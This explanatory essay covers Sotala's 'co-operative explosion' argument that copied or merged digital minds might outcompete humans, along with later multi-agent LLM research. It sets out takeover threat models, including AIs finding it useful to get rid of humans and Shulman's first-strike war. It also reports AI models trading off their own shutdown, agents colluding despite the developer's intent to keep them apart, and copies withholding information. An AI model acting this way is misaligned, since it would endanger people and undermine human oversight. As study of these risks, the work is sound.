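# Kaj Sotala's "Intelligence Explosion vs. Co-operative Explosion"

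## The post and the debate it answered

"Intelligence Explosion vs. Co-operative Explosion" is a blog post about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Kaj Sotala published it on 16 April 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. At the time he was at the University of Helsinki and was a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. In an intelligence explosion, an AI improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself further. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines. Sotala worried instead that new minds could become dangerous by co-operating far more tightly than people can. He called a rapid gain in power of this kind a co-operative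 explosion.

Sotala got the idea for the post from reading *The Righteous Mind*, a then-new book by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, and a 2008 debate about AI between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. Luke Muehlhauser asked him in the spring of 2012 to summarise the debate, according to LessWrong's page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, and Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how AI would arrive. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century and that it carried almost unprecedented risk. They disagreed about the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky nicknamed a hard, or very fast, takeoff "FOOM", which by his own definition, as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, would take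 weeks or hours. Sotala's summary later appeared in a book of the whole exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). There Hanson puts the chance that a single hand-coded AI will go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, while Yudkowsky puts it above 10%.

Yudkowsky built his case on optimization power, the ability of a process to hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Putting car parts together at random almost never produces a car that drives, but engineers reliably build one, so they have a lot of optimization power. Natural selection has some too, but it has hardly ever improved its own workings. It produced cats and people while the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection stayed much the same. An AI able to rewrite its own code could change even its basic process of optimization.

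On this view, how far self-improvement could go depends on how much of the AI's performance comes from the parts it can improve. Suppose a team makes a tool 50% better, and that tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance. The team gains 2.5%, perhaps too little to help it find the next improvement. If the improved part accounts for half of the performance, the gain is 25%, and the cycle has a much better chance of continuing.

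Hanson distrusted an abstraction based on a few remote events, and preferred models that economists had tried out on many cases of growth. His main point, which he had already made in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), was that a worldwide division of labour made humans rich, and that futurists keep imagining space colonies, factories or AIs that could do without it. A lone project must compete with everyone who shares improvements. In the debate he offered Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart's team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools, and invented the computer mouse in the process. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominance.

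Hanson's other evidence was that the advantage of going first has shrunk. A tiny lineage of early humans gave rise to everyone now alive. The first farmers gained less. In several regions, invading farmers supplied only about 20–50% of the later population because the locals learned their methods. By his estimate, starting the Industrial Revolution increased the share of people descended from the Western Europeans of 1500 by less than a factor of 2.5, and Britain gained little relative to its neighbours.

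Hanson also argued, in a 1994 essay on uploads, that new minds need not be a threat. An upload is a hypothetical human mind copied from a brain and run as software. Hanson answered the worry that uploads would seize everything by saying that short people could also kill all the tall people tonight. Most societies contain many subgroups that could win by force if they could co-ordinate, but they rarely try, because their members have friends on the other side and cannot be sure who would be next. He thought the way to keep the peace was to integrate uploads fully into society.

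Sotala noticed that both men kept returning to co-operation without quite making it their subject. Hanson argued that large co-operating groups beat loners, and that people are safe because hostile groups find it hard to co-ordinate. If both are true, the minds to fear are the ones that co-ordinate easily. A commenter on the LessWrong rerun of *Dreams of Autarky* made a similar point, arguing that an AI could speed up the processes around it more easily by copying itself than by bringing humans up to speed, and that interdependence doesn't help people who are not part of it.

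### Rowboats and superorganisms

A superorganism is a group of organisms or minds that acts as one, with its members' separate interests largely suppressed. The usual obstacle is free riding, which means benefiting from a group's efforts without contributing. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012), a companion paper to the post, takes the standard account of free riding from the economist Mancur Olson. When everyone benefits from a good and nobody can be excluded from it, one member's contribution makes a negligible difference, so each member has a reason to leave the contributing to others.

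Haidt uses a boat race to explain how life got past this obstacle. A hundred people set out, each in a separate rowboat, in a race with no rule about vehicles. Halfway along, a boat with two rowers overtakes the leader. Next come three such boats tied into one, with six identical siblings rowing in time while a seventh steers. Just before the finish, twenty-four sisters in a rented motorboat pass them all.

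The solo rowers stand for simple cells such as bacteria. The pair stands for the cells that arose around two billion years ago, when one bacterium came to live inside another. Its descendants, the mitochondria, reproduce only when the whole cell does, so they have little to gain by competing with it. The long boat is the multicellular body, whose cells carry the same genes and reach the next generation only through its sperm or eggs. The motorboat is the insect colony, where a queen lays the eggs and workers do nearly everything else. Biologists call such events major transitions, and John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry counted only eight clear examples, the last of which is human societies. Haidt says that in each transition something suppressed free riding, the parts could then specialise, and the new unit outcompeted simpler rivals. Colonial insects make up 2% of insect species but most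 of the weight of all insects.

The "outcompeted" organisms in these examples survived. Cells with mitochondria did not replace bacteria, which are still everywhere, and the other 98% of insect species are still around. Haidt writes that the insect colonies took the best feeding and breeding sites and pushed their competitors to marginal ground, which is a milder fate than extinction but still a bad one.

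Yudkowsky had already discussed the same events in *Life's Story Continues* (2008), where he dismissed single-celled eukaryotes, the cells with mitochondria, with the words "Meh, so what". Sotala quotes this line as a sign that Yudkowsky missed something. The choice of quotation is slightly unfair, because in the same post Yudkowsky explains the cell boundary as a device that gives a set of genes one shared reproductive fate and lets them keep what they produce, which is close to Haidt's point about free riding. The two differ in emphasis, with Yudkowsky asking whether an event changed how evolution searches and Sotala asking whether it let separate units work as one. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post added that mitochondria gave cells enough energy to run much larger genomes, which would make that transition important on either view.

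### The argument and its limits

Sotala did not number his premises, but his reasoning comes to this:

1. In the history of life, groups that found a way to suppress free riding and divide labour repeatedly outcompeted simpler rivals.
2. Human groups manage this only in part. An organelle dies with its cell, while the employees of a failed company find new jobs, and they follow their own interests in the meantime. People merge most fully in war, and group loyalty tends to damage their judgement.
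3. New kinds of groups could be larger and more cohesive than human ones, and less dependent on crippling their members' rationality to stay together.
4. Many of the ways to create such groups could give them values quite different from human values.
5. None of this requires any AI to improve its own intelligence rapidly.

So people should regard a co-operative explosion as dangerous even if they think a hard takeoff is impossible.

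Sotala names three routes for the third premise. AIs could copy themselves and share one goal. Copies of one uploaded person could work together as a "copy clan", an idea he takes from Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Separate minds could also merge into one through high-bandwidth connections.

Copying AIs are therefore one route among several, and an objection that rules them out leaves the others open. Sotala says that even if no single superorganism could take over, this would be little comfort to ordinary humans caught in the crossfire, and he does not claim that one must take over. In the companion paper he adds that coalitions of digital minds might keep each other in check until something broke the balance.

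Yudkowsky had made a related argument near the end of the 2008 debate. He said that even if no AI project outpaced the others, the AIs as a group might outpace humans and find it useful to get rid of them. Hanson replied that large-scale co-ordination depends on institutions, and that AIs would not want to threaten the institutions that kept the peace among themselves. Sotala does not answer this objection in his post. He returned to the possibility in later work on collective takeoff, in which a community of AIs, rather than a single AI, outgrows human society.

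One commenter proposed a test. If cohesion is worth so much, military units should beat companies at ordinary company work when given the same money, and armies should be bidding for contracts to mine coal or repair power lines. They do not seem to be. This is a fair objection to any general claim that the more cohesive group wins. It weakens Sotala's narrower claim less, because soldiers keep their private interests and bond most strongly under fire. A platoon repairing power lines still has all the human limits described in the second premise.

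The post drew 62 comments but fairly little attention afterward. Four months later, the LessWrong wiki entry *Superorganism* (Altair and Sotala, 2012) listed it as the only blog post on the subject. According to the entry, "superorganism" usually referred to collections of uploads on LessWrong, so the copying AIs had already become secondary.

### How much depends on group selection

The sharpest objections in the comments were about biology. Haidt relies on group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because it helps groups outcompete other groups, even if it harms the individuals who carry it. Biologists had long been wary of this idea because free riders within a group can outbreed the helpers before the group's advantage takes effect. Commenters argued that kin selection, which traces helping to genes shared by relatives, already explains most of what Haidt credits to group selection,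 and that reciprocity explains much of the rest. They added that newer models of group selection are largely mathematically equivalent to kin selection. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson rejected that equivalence in 2010, but at least one participant in the thread became less confident in Haidt's theories after reading the critics.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave kin selection its standard form in 1964. A gene for helping spreads when

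r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the recipient gains. The relatedness r is roughly the chance that both inherited the same copy of a gene from a common ancestor.

If an act leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and the recipient with 1.5 more, the pair gains half an offspring. Between full siblings, r is 0.5, so r × b is 0.75. This is less than the helper's loss of 1, so the helping does not evolve even though it would benefit the pair. The benefit would have to exceed 2. Between clones, r is 1, so r × b is 1.5 and the helping spreads. For clones the rule reduces to b > c, so any act with a net gain for the pair satisfies it, and the individual's interest no longer conflicts with the pair's.

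Haidt's boats fit this rule quite well. The cells of a body are clones, apart from mutations, and cancer can develop when a line of cells mutates and stops co-operating. Insect colonies are families with r below 1, and some conflict remains in them. Honeybee workers, for example, eat eggs that other workers have laid. Mitochondria are the exception, because the two original bacteria were not close kin and relatedness cannot explain their partnership. The partnership holds together because neither partner can now reproduce without the other.

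Most of Sotala's first premise therefore survives without group selection. It requires that some units be either very closely related or bound to a common reproductive fate, and that such units have historically spread. Copies of one mind even seem to fit the favourable case, where r is 1. Haidt's theory of human nature, in which war and politics activate adaptations that evolved for the good of the group, does not survive. Sotala uses that theory to explain why people sometimes merge into a larger whole, but his second premise requires only the observation that they usually don't.

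For AIs, however, Hamilton's rule is only an analogy. It describes which genes spread over many generations, and an AI that people design or train need not have such a history. Identical code also does not guarantee a common purpose. Two copies of a program, each built to keep itself running, would compete for the last free server, while two unrelated programs built to bring about the same state of the world might co-operate fully. Sotala argues in the companion paper that self-interest is a natural consequence of evolution and that a designer might build minds without it. Evolutionary reasoning does apply literally if copies vary and compete for hardware, and Shulman examines such pressures on uploads.

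Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, complains in *Foom Debate, Again* that the supply of analogies for AI is unlimited and that everyone has a different favourite. The same complaint applies to Haidt's boat analogy. Eight transitions in four billion years make it believable that a new way to suppress free riding could matter enormously, but they give no way to estimate how likely AIs are to find one.

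### Two explosions or one

One commenter replied to Sotala only to agree that co-operation is one way to make an optimization process more powerful. If that is right, the post's title contrasts two descriptions of the same thing.

In the companion paper, Sotala defines intelligence in terms of mental faculties, and optimization power as an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies, its resources and its ability to obtain more of them. By these definitions, a group that gains power by co-operating better has gained optimization power. Yudkowsky's terms also cover groups. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include those that are well coordinated.

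The two explosions have different causes, so different things could stop them. An intelligence explosion depends on the returns to improving a mind. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, the process fizzles out. A co-operative explosion depends on minds that do not free ride and on work that divides well among them. It could fail if the members' goals drift apart or they get in one another's way, even if a single mind could become clever without limit. A reader who doubts the first explosion therefore need not doubt the second, and Sotala's conclusion depends only on this point. Yudkowsky would probably still have considered the first more likely. In the debate he remarked that a billion squirrel brains could not compete with one human brain, because biological brains are bad at combining their efforts.

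In Sotala's term "co-operative explosion", "explosion" is the less apt word. In Good's intelligence explosion, each improvement helps produce the next. The major transitions were separate steps, often hundreds of millions of years apart, and one new kind of group does not obviously lead to the next. The companion paper does describe something like a loop, which Sotala takes from Hanson's economics. If a copy earns more than its hardware costs, it is worth running another, and this continues until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. That would give a fast rise with a ceiling. The ceiling might lift if the copies also worked on improving themselves. Sotala describes how a mind could do this by making thousands or even millions of copies of itself, trying a different modification on each, testing them at length and deleting the ones that turn out worse. The copying would then be part of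 the self-improvement, and it would be hard to tell the two explosions apart.

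## Why copies might co-operate better than people

Free riding gets worse as a group grows. Suppose each member can pay 1 into a shared project, and each payment produces 3 in benefits, split equally among all members. In a group of two, someone who pays gets 1.5 back and has a reason to pay. In a group of a hundred, the payer gets back 0.03. If everyone paid, each would gain 2, but anyone who held back while the others paid would gain more. Sotala takes a real case from Mancur Olson's work, in which a large company may pay for lobbying that helps its whole industry because its own share of the benefit covers the cost. The small companies then contribute nothing, and the industry lobbies less than would be good for it.

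Real people do somewhat better than this. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that players in laboratory versions of the game usually contribute a fair amount at first and less as the rounds go on. Punishments and rewards can keep contributions up, but someone has to pay for them.

Companies rely on rewards of this kind, and some people have claimed that corporations are already superintelligent. Sotala rejects the claim in his post because employees are not bound to their firm the way organelles are bound to their cell. In the companion paper he answers a version of it from James Bach, who argued that AI would make organisations more powerful without changing them in kind. Sotala replies that adding people lets an organisation do more things at once but does not make anyone think faster. Large organisations also lose efficiency as they grow, and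 small interest groups inside them can divert them from their original goals.

A commenter pointed out that the comparison might not hold for uploads. An upload running on hardware its employer pays for could not easily leave, and most of its friends would also be inside the company. It could have ordinary selfish motives and still depend on the firm almost as an organelle depends on its cell. The tight groups might then form by company rather than by whether their members are uploads or humans.

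### Many copies, one goal

The first of Sotala's three routes removes the private interest. A programmer gives an AI a single goal about the state of the world, such as making paperclips, and no separate concern for itself. The AI copies itself onto whatever machines it can get. Each copy has the same goal and knows that the others have it, so none needs to monitor or pay the others. In the shared-project example, each copy counts the full 3 that its payment produces, however large the group is, so it always pays. Clones are in the same position under Hamilton's rule.

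Self-preservation could undermine co-operation between copies, because an AI with almost any goal has some reason to stay in existence so that it can work toward that goal. Sotala answers that this reason weakens as the number of copies grows. If a thousand others will carry on the work, losing one copy sets the goal back very little.

The wording of the goal matters a great deal, though. Suppose two copies, A and B, are on a machine that can run only one of them overnight. Each wants "this task done". A has a 60% chance of finishing by morning, and B, which has already loaded the data, has a 90% chance. Both prefer that B runs, so A shuts down voluntarily. If both copies instead had the goal "I keep running", like the programs that would compete for the last free server, they would conflict even though their goals are worded identically. "I" refers to a different copy in each case, so each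 copy ranks first the outcome that the other ranks last.

A goal of this second kind may not look selfish. For example, an AI that learned the goal "I pass my test" in training would help its copies only when helping also improved its own result. Many human desires also refer to the person who has them, so copying a person would not by itself produce a co-operative group.

### Copy clans

Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he says this willingness could have several sources. Some people agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. More than a third of philosophers surveyed in 2009 accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Other people might regard deletion as death but accept it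 for a cause, as soldiers do. Even an upload who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to encourage this willingness. If she cares equally about two copies she is about to make, she is most likely to get what she wants if they care about each other as much as about themselves.

The clan would work roughly as follows:

1. An upload saves its state at a moment when it is rested and focused.
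2. When a short job comes in, the clan runs a copy from that state, deletes it after perhaps an hour, and uses the hardware for a fresh copy. For a longer job, an upload first learns the background and saves a new state, and short-lived copies start from there.
3. The clan tests the loyalty of copies with psychological tests and staged situations, and by inspecting their software directly. All copies start from the same state, so the results apply to every one of them.
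4. It deletes each copy before experience has had time to change the copy's values.

Shulman thinks the second step alone might raise productivity severalfold on short tasks. The last two steps would give the clan any number of workers with the same known motives.

Shulman illustrates the difference with a war between two powers that have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but the retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could restore its lost members from saved states as it built new hardware with the spoils, so its members would consider the loss no worse than routine deletion. This assumes that the saved states and enough industry to rebuild survive the retaliation, which an enemy would presumably try to prevent. Still, the example shows why threats against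 members' lives would deter a superorganism less than they deter people. Shulman also describes a peaceful use, in which rival superorganisms could admit joint teams of arms inspectors and reset them regularly so that none could carry secrets home.

### Merged minds

The third route is to join separate minds into one. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) start from the brain's two hemispheres, which communicate through some 200–250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut these fibres, two conscious minds result, each with its own knowledge and preferences. Sotala and Valpola suggest that a sufficiently rich connection between two brains would merge their minds. They guess that this would need at least millions of links, while implants at the time had hundreds at most. Their preferred method is an exocortex, an artificial extension that the brain would learn to use over days or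 even years. If both minds were already uploads, linking them would be a software problem.

Merging minds would address free riding by making each member want what the group wants. It would also let each mind use knowledge it did not know it needed. An economist merged with a physicist could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have thought to ask about.

However, merging requires much of the trust that it would create. Someone might build a flawed mind on purpose to sabotage an enemy's merger from inside. Two minds might also be wrong about how much they agree. Sotala and Valpola imagine a pair who merge to promote communism and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Copies of one mind would at least begin with the same preferences, so merging adds most to co-operation between minds that start out different.

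Even without merging, copies might communicate better than people. Sotala attributes many human misunderstandings to people attaching different concepts to the same words, a problem copies would mostly avoid. Digital minds might also send each other far more information at once than speech can carry. If a skill can be separated from the rest of a mind, one copy could learn it and pass it to the others as a module. In the extreme case, a population could rely on a few shared modules and learn very little individually. Sotala acknowledges that much of this depends on minds being easy to understand and modify.

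### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that minds with the same values can co-ordinate better, but doubted that the improvement would be large and thought the drawbacks could be serious.

Hanson's first argument is that, historically, successful systems have shared values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one brain have more similar values than the members of a species do, and so do the members of a team compared with those of a nation. Even if sharing more values helps, Hanson says, this would only justify groups somewhat larger than today's, and nothing like a single group that runs the world. But none of these systems could copy a mind. A nation has to raise each new citizen from birth, and some will reject what they are taught. The historical record is therefore rather weak evidence about uploads or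 AIs, though it is decent evidence about people.

Wei Dai made a similar objection under Sotala's post, offering as an intuition that high-fidelity value sharing, of the kind that copying and resetting minds would allow, "would be a major breakthrough, and not just an incremental improvement". Another commenter replied that people can already write their values down and copy the text perfectly, and that the hard part is getting others to adopt them, but conceded that copying a whole mind would avoid this difficulty. It would also avoid a problem that Hanson raises, which is that the values in a large mind may not sit in a small separate file, because nobody would need to locate the values in order to copy them.

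However, copies are guaranteed to agree only at the start. Hanson expects minds that adapt to different jobs to develop different values, and expects that finding and correcting the differences would be expensive. Shulman's resets prevent this drift by erasing what each copy has learned. If one copy of a lawyer spends a year on tax and another spends it on shipping, there may be no easy way to merge the two, and a single version that does both jobs may be worse at each than the specialist. This is a strong point about uploads, but it applies less to language models, because a developer can collect the work of many instances and train the next version on all of it. That training may also change the model's goals, so the developer would have to test them again.

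Hanson also doubts that people could become much more loyal without losing something else, such as mental agility, since evolution has already adapted human minds to working in loyal teams. That argument does not apply to AIs because it is based on human evolutionary history.

Sotala's point that agents with perfectly matched values can still co-ordinate poorly applies fully to AIs. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten instances of the same model play a 20-round game. To finish a task, an instance needed information that others held. Asking for and sending information carried no penalty, the sender kept its own copy, and every instance was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Among eight models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as perfect play would have, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%, and OpenAI's o3 completed only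 17%, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini.

These low scores have different causes. When software sent all the requests, o3 reached 15%, but when software answered all the requests, it reached 95%. The o3 instances could do the work but withheld information they could have shared at no disadvantage to themselves. This is evidence that telling copies to pursue a common goal does not reliably give them one. Claude Sonnet 4 is closer to what Hanson had in mind. Its instances did share information, reaching 91% when software made the requests, and much of their shortfall came from organising their own requests less well.

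Hanson's last argument is that property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains Shulman describes, and with fewer resources. An upload could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Clans would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from each other, so applying the same rules among their own members would take little extra effort. AIs that can make and keep agreements could use the same methods. This would weaken the case for superorganisms, but not necessarily the worry about tightly co-operating AIs, since AIs bound by contract would still be working together. Hanson expects humans to be parties to the contracts, which is what matters to them, while a group held together by shared values has no need to include humans.

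In a note added to the post, Hanson conceded that at some natural scale of training, all the workers in a range of jobs would be copies of one intensively trained upload, and that these copies would find it a bit easier to co-ordinate. He saw no reason for this to extend much further. With language models the scale has turned out to be very large, so his concession covers more than it seemed to. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, observe that AI agents that meet each other often run on the same family of models, partly because users choose among the few most capable ones.

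### How language models treat their copies

Language models allow a partial test, because developers routinely run many instances of the same model. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, built a simulation much like the "I keep running" example. Each instance paid 10 credits per round for upkeep and faced permanent shutdown if its balance fell below zero. It chose between options that paid different amounts to itself and to another agent. The researchers varied only the rules of the game and whether they described the other agent as the instance's own "continuation", a "fork" of it, or a different model. The descriptions of the continuation and the fork differed only in that word.

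GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation or a fork as highly as its own. It usually accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would gain 10,000 credits, but almost never if a fork would gain them. An agent that cared only about the total number of credits would have accepted both trades, and one that cared only about its own survival would have refused both. GLM 5.3 behaved broadly like GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 was willing to be the one shut down, and was generous to nearly everyone, including unrelated models, with the main exception of an agent that spent its spare credits on video games. Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its own copies when Perrault and Wilder told it that they would run the evaluation many times and score the average number of credits.

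So the same weights do not yet imply the same goals in different contexts. Perrault and Wilder say that current models lack very firm dispositions in this area and that changing the framing can greatly alter their behaviour. The scenario was also plainly artificial, and this came up in some of the models' reasoning.

Copies might co-operate even without a shared goal, if each expects the other to choose as it does. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two co-operators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose that when one player switches from co-operating to defecting, the other makes the same switch with probability p. The first player then gets an average of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3, or 3 − 2p, which is less than the 2 it gets when both co-operate if p is above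 one half. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. A player that counts only the effects of its own choice will defect even against an exact copy.

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a single round of such a game and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always co-operated at 100%, switching fully to co-operation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 co-operated most at 80% and not at all at 100%, although it co-operated at high rates at 100% when the researchers named a benchmark as the source of the score. The models mostly reasoned about how to get their own best result and seldom mentioned the common good. This kind of co-operation is more fragile than the kind Sotala describes, because it lasts only as long as each copy believes that the others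 will mirror it. The evidence of similarity is also easy to fake, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that supposedly came from random coin tosses.

A shared label can influence how AI agents co-operate more than a shared model family does. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. When the agents could see family names, they split into factions along those lines, although nothing in the task rewarded it. They did the same when the researchers shuffled the names or replaced them with colours. Without labels, agents from the same family did not tend to band together. Adding labels also cut the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

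Models can also co-operate on a large scale without being told to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents worked together even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some risked their own tasks for the "collective", though the agents sometimes came into conflict. Perrault and Wilder caution that the public evidence does not show why they co-operated. The agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, in which case they should keep helping one another even when their interests diverge. But if each agent helped because it expected help with its own task, they should stop at that point.

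Perrault and Wilder expect future models to have more lasting dispositions, because developers want agents that can work as persistent "employees" and deal with others whose goals differ from their own. Copies of such a model would be more predictable to one another. But they would co-operate as Sotala describes only if their lasting concern was for the task, not for each instance's own record or survival.

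## How much a team of copies can add

Copies that co-operate willingly may still achieve little together. A commenter under Sotala's post argued that brain matter is much more powerful as one organism than as several, because a human can easily solve problems that "five cats never could, no matter how they cooperated". Another commenter called this comparison unfair, since the question is what many cats can do that one cat cannot. People working together built the internet, which no single person could have done.

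The two commenters have different cases in mind. Extra copies don't help with a problem that contains a step no copy could ever manage, but a group may get much further than any of its members if each copy can manage every step at least occasionally. The objection about cats therefore works well against a swarm of weak AIs, but less well against copies of a mind already about as capable as a person.

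### Dividing the work

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described a limit on what extra processors can achieve, and it applies to extra workers too. Suppose n workers can share a fraction f of a task evenly, and one worker must do the rest alone. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If a task would take one copy 100 hours, and 95 of those hours could be divided perfectly among copies, a thousand copies would finish the divisible part in about six minutes. The other five hours would remain, so the whole task would take 5.1 hours, making it about 20 times faster. A hundred copies would make it almost 17 times faster, and a million would still fall just short of 20. Only a faster copy or a better method would shorten the remaining five hours.

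The computer scientist John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger job. Suppose the thousand copies work for 100 hours and again spend five of them on work that only one copy can do. In the other 95 hours they do 95,000 hours of divisible work, and one copy would need about 950 times as long to do it all. Both calculations are correct, but the situation is closer to Amdahl's case when the copies need one crucial idea and closer to Gustafson's when they want to search all the world's software for flaws.

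Few real tasks divide neatly into two parts. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, where agents can start a step only after finishing the steps it depends on. Early on, only one step may be available, leaving the other agents with nothing to do. The longest chain of dependent steps sets a minimum time for the task, however many agents work on it.

Neither formula includes the effort spent on co-ordination. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) describes an estimate by Toby Ord that measures effort in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each therefore used half as many, and the group could in theory finish in half the time. On Ord's figures, using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.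 If that ratio held at larger scales, a thousand copies would do as well as one copy with 27 to 125 times the tokens. Economists find a similar loss in large groups of people and call it "stepping on toes".

### When sharing helps

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding more agents mainly speeds up the work. The gains often shrink very quickly on harder problems, so Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs.

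Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found a partial counterexample. They gave identical copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 25 grid-world games without instructions, so the copies had to work out the rules and the goal. Copies in a team reported their findings in a shared log. Teams of five solved 8.0% of the games completely, while the best of five separate copies solved 2.2%. Matching the team would have taken 33 separate copies. The model failed one game in all 64 solo attempts, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time.

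A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a game has six levels, a copy has an even chance of passing each one, and a failure ends its run. A copy working alone finishes 1.6% of the time, and at least one of five separate copies finishes 7.6% of the time. If the copies instead share what they learn, so that all five go on whenever one of them passes a level, the team gets stuck on a level only when all five fail it. That happens one time in 32, so the team finishes the game 83% of the time. But the team can't finish if any level is impossible for every copy. The teams of five never solved 21 of the 25 games.

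A better model can also be worth more than extra copies of a weaker one. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on these games. But copies of a strong model also gained from working together. In 96 hours, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes. The best copy working alone reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes.

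Communication made the teams playing the games use nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate copies. It also made them do worse at first, until each copy had written about 400,000 tokens. The copies also needed a way to tell whether a finding was any good. In the games, they could tell by whether a copy passed a level. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the feedback may not show which partial solution is better, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

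### The cost of sameness

A commenter on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* gave two reasons to expect less from copies than from the same number of different people. If each copy takes one page of search results and follows up the interesting references, the copies will keep arriving at the same papers, because they find the same things interesting. They will also all neglect any line of research that looks unpromising to one of them. The commenter suggested that a billion Einsteins might ignore quantum physics. Einstein in fact helped to found the field, though he spent decades resisting the form it took.

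Duplicated searches are the easier problem to fix. Park and colleagues had each copy claim a numbered slot and declare an approach that differed from those already claimed. A copy that adopted another's approach had to keep one variation of its own. Rules like these lead the copies to try different ideas from among those they can think of, but do not supply an idea that none of them would consider.

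Shared errors set a limit rather like Amdahl's. Suppose n copies estimate some quantity and average their answers. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent estimators, and no number of copies is worth more than five. If ρ is 0.05, the ceiling is 20.

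Real groups of agents show some of this sameness. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests of how groups of the company's own models behave. According to a Chinese account of the study by 冷眸, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), agents built on the same model varied little and tended to make the same key decisions. When the researchers split the relevant information among the agents, even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the information. 一水's *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (2026) adds that agents sometimes followed the majority and ignored the few that held the crucial evidence.

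Mixing different models should reduce shared errors. In the formula, lowering ρ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from five estimators to ten. Members of a mixed team should also be better at catching one another's mistakes. But they differ in quality, and Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents diluted an expert's judgement by compromising with non-experts. A mixed team also loses any benefit copies get from starting with the same values.

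### Teams and single agents at equal cost

A team's success does not prove that teamwork caused it, since one agent with the same amount of computing might have done as well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six benchmarks by comparing single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same.

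The results depended on the task. Teams with a lead agent scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions. This is a relative gain, so a score of 30% would become about 54%. Teams of equals gained 9.2% on web browsing. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Dividing a fixed budget among several agents left each one with too little room to reason about the whole plan.

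Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent could do more than 45% of a task. They estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked in isolation, but 4.4-fold when a lead agent checked the work before combining it. These are loose tendencies, since their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

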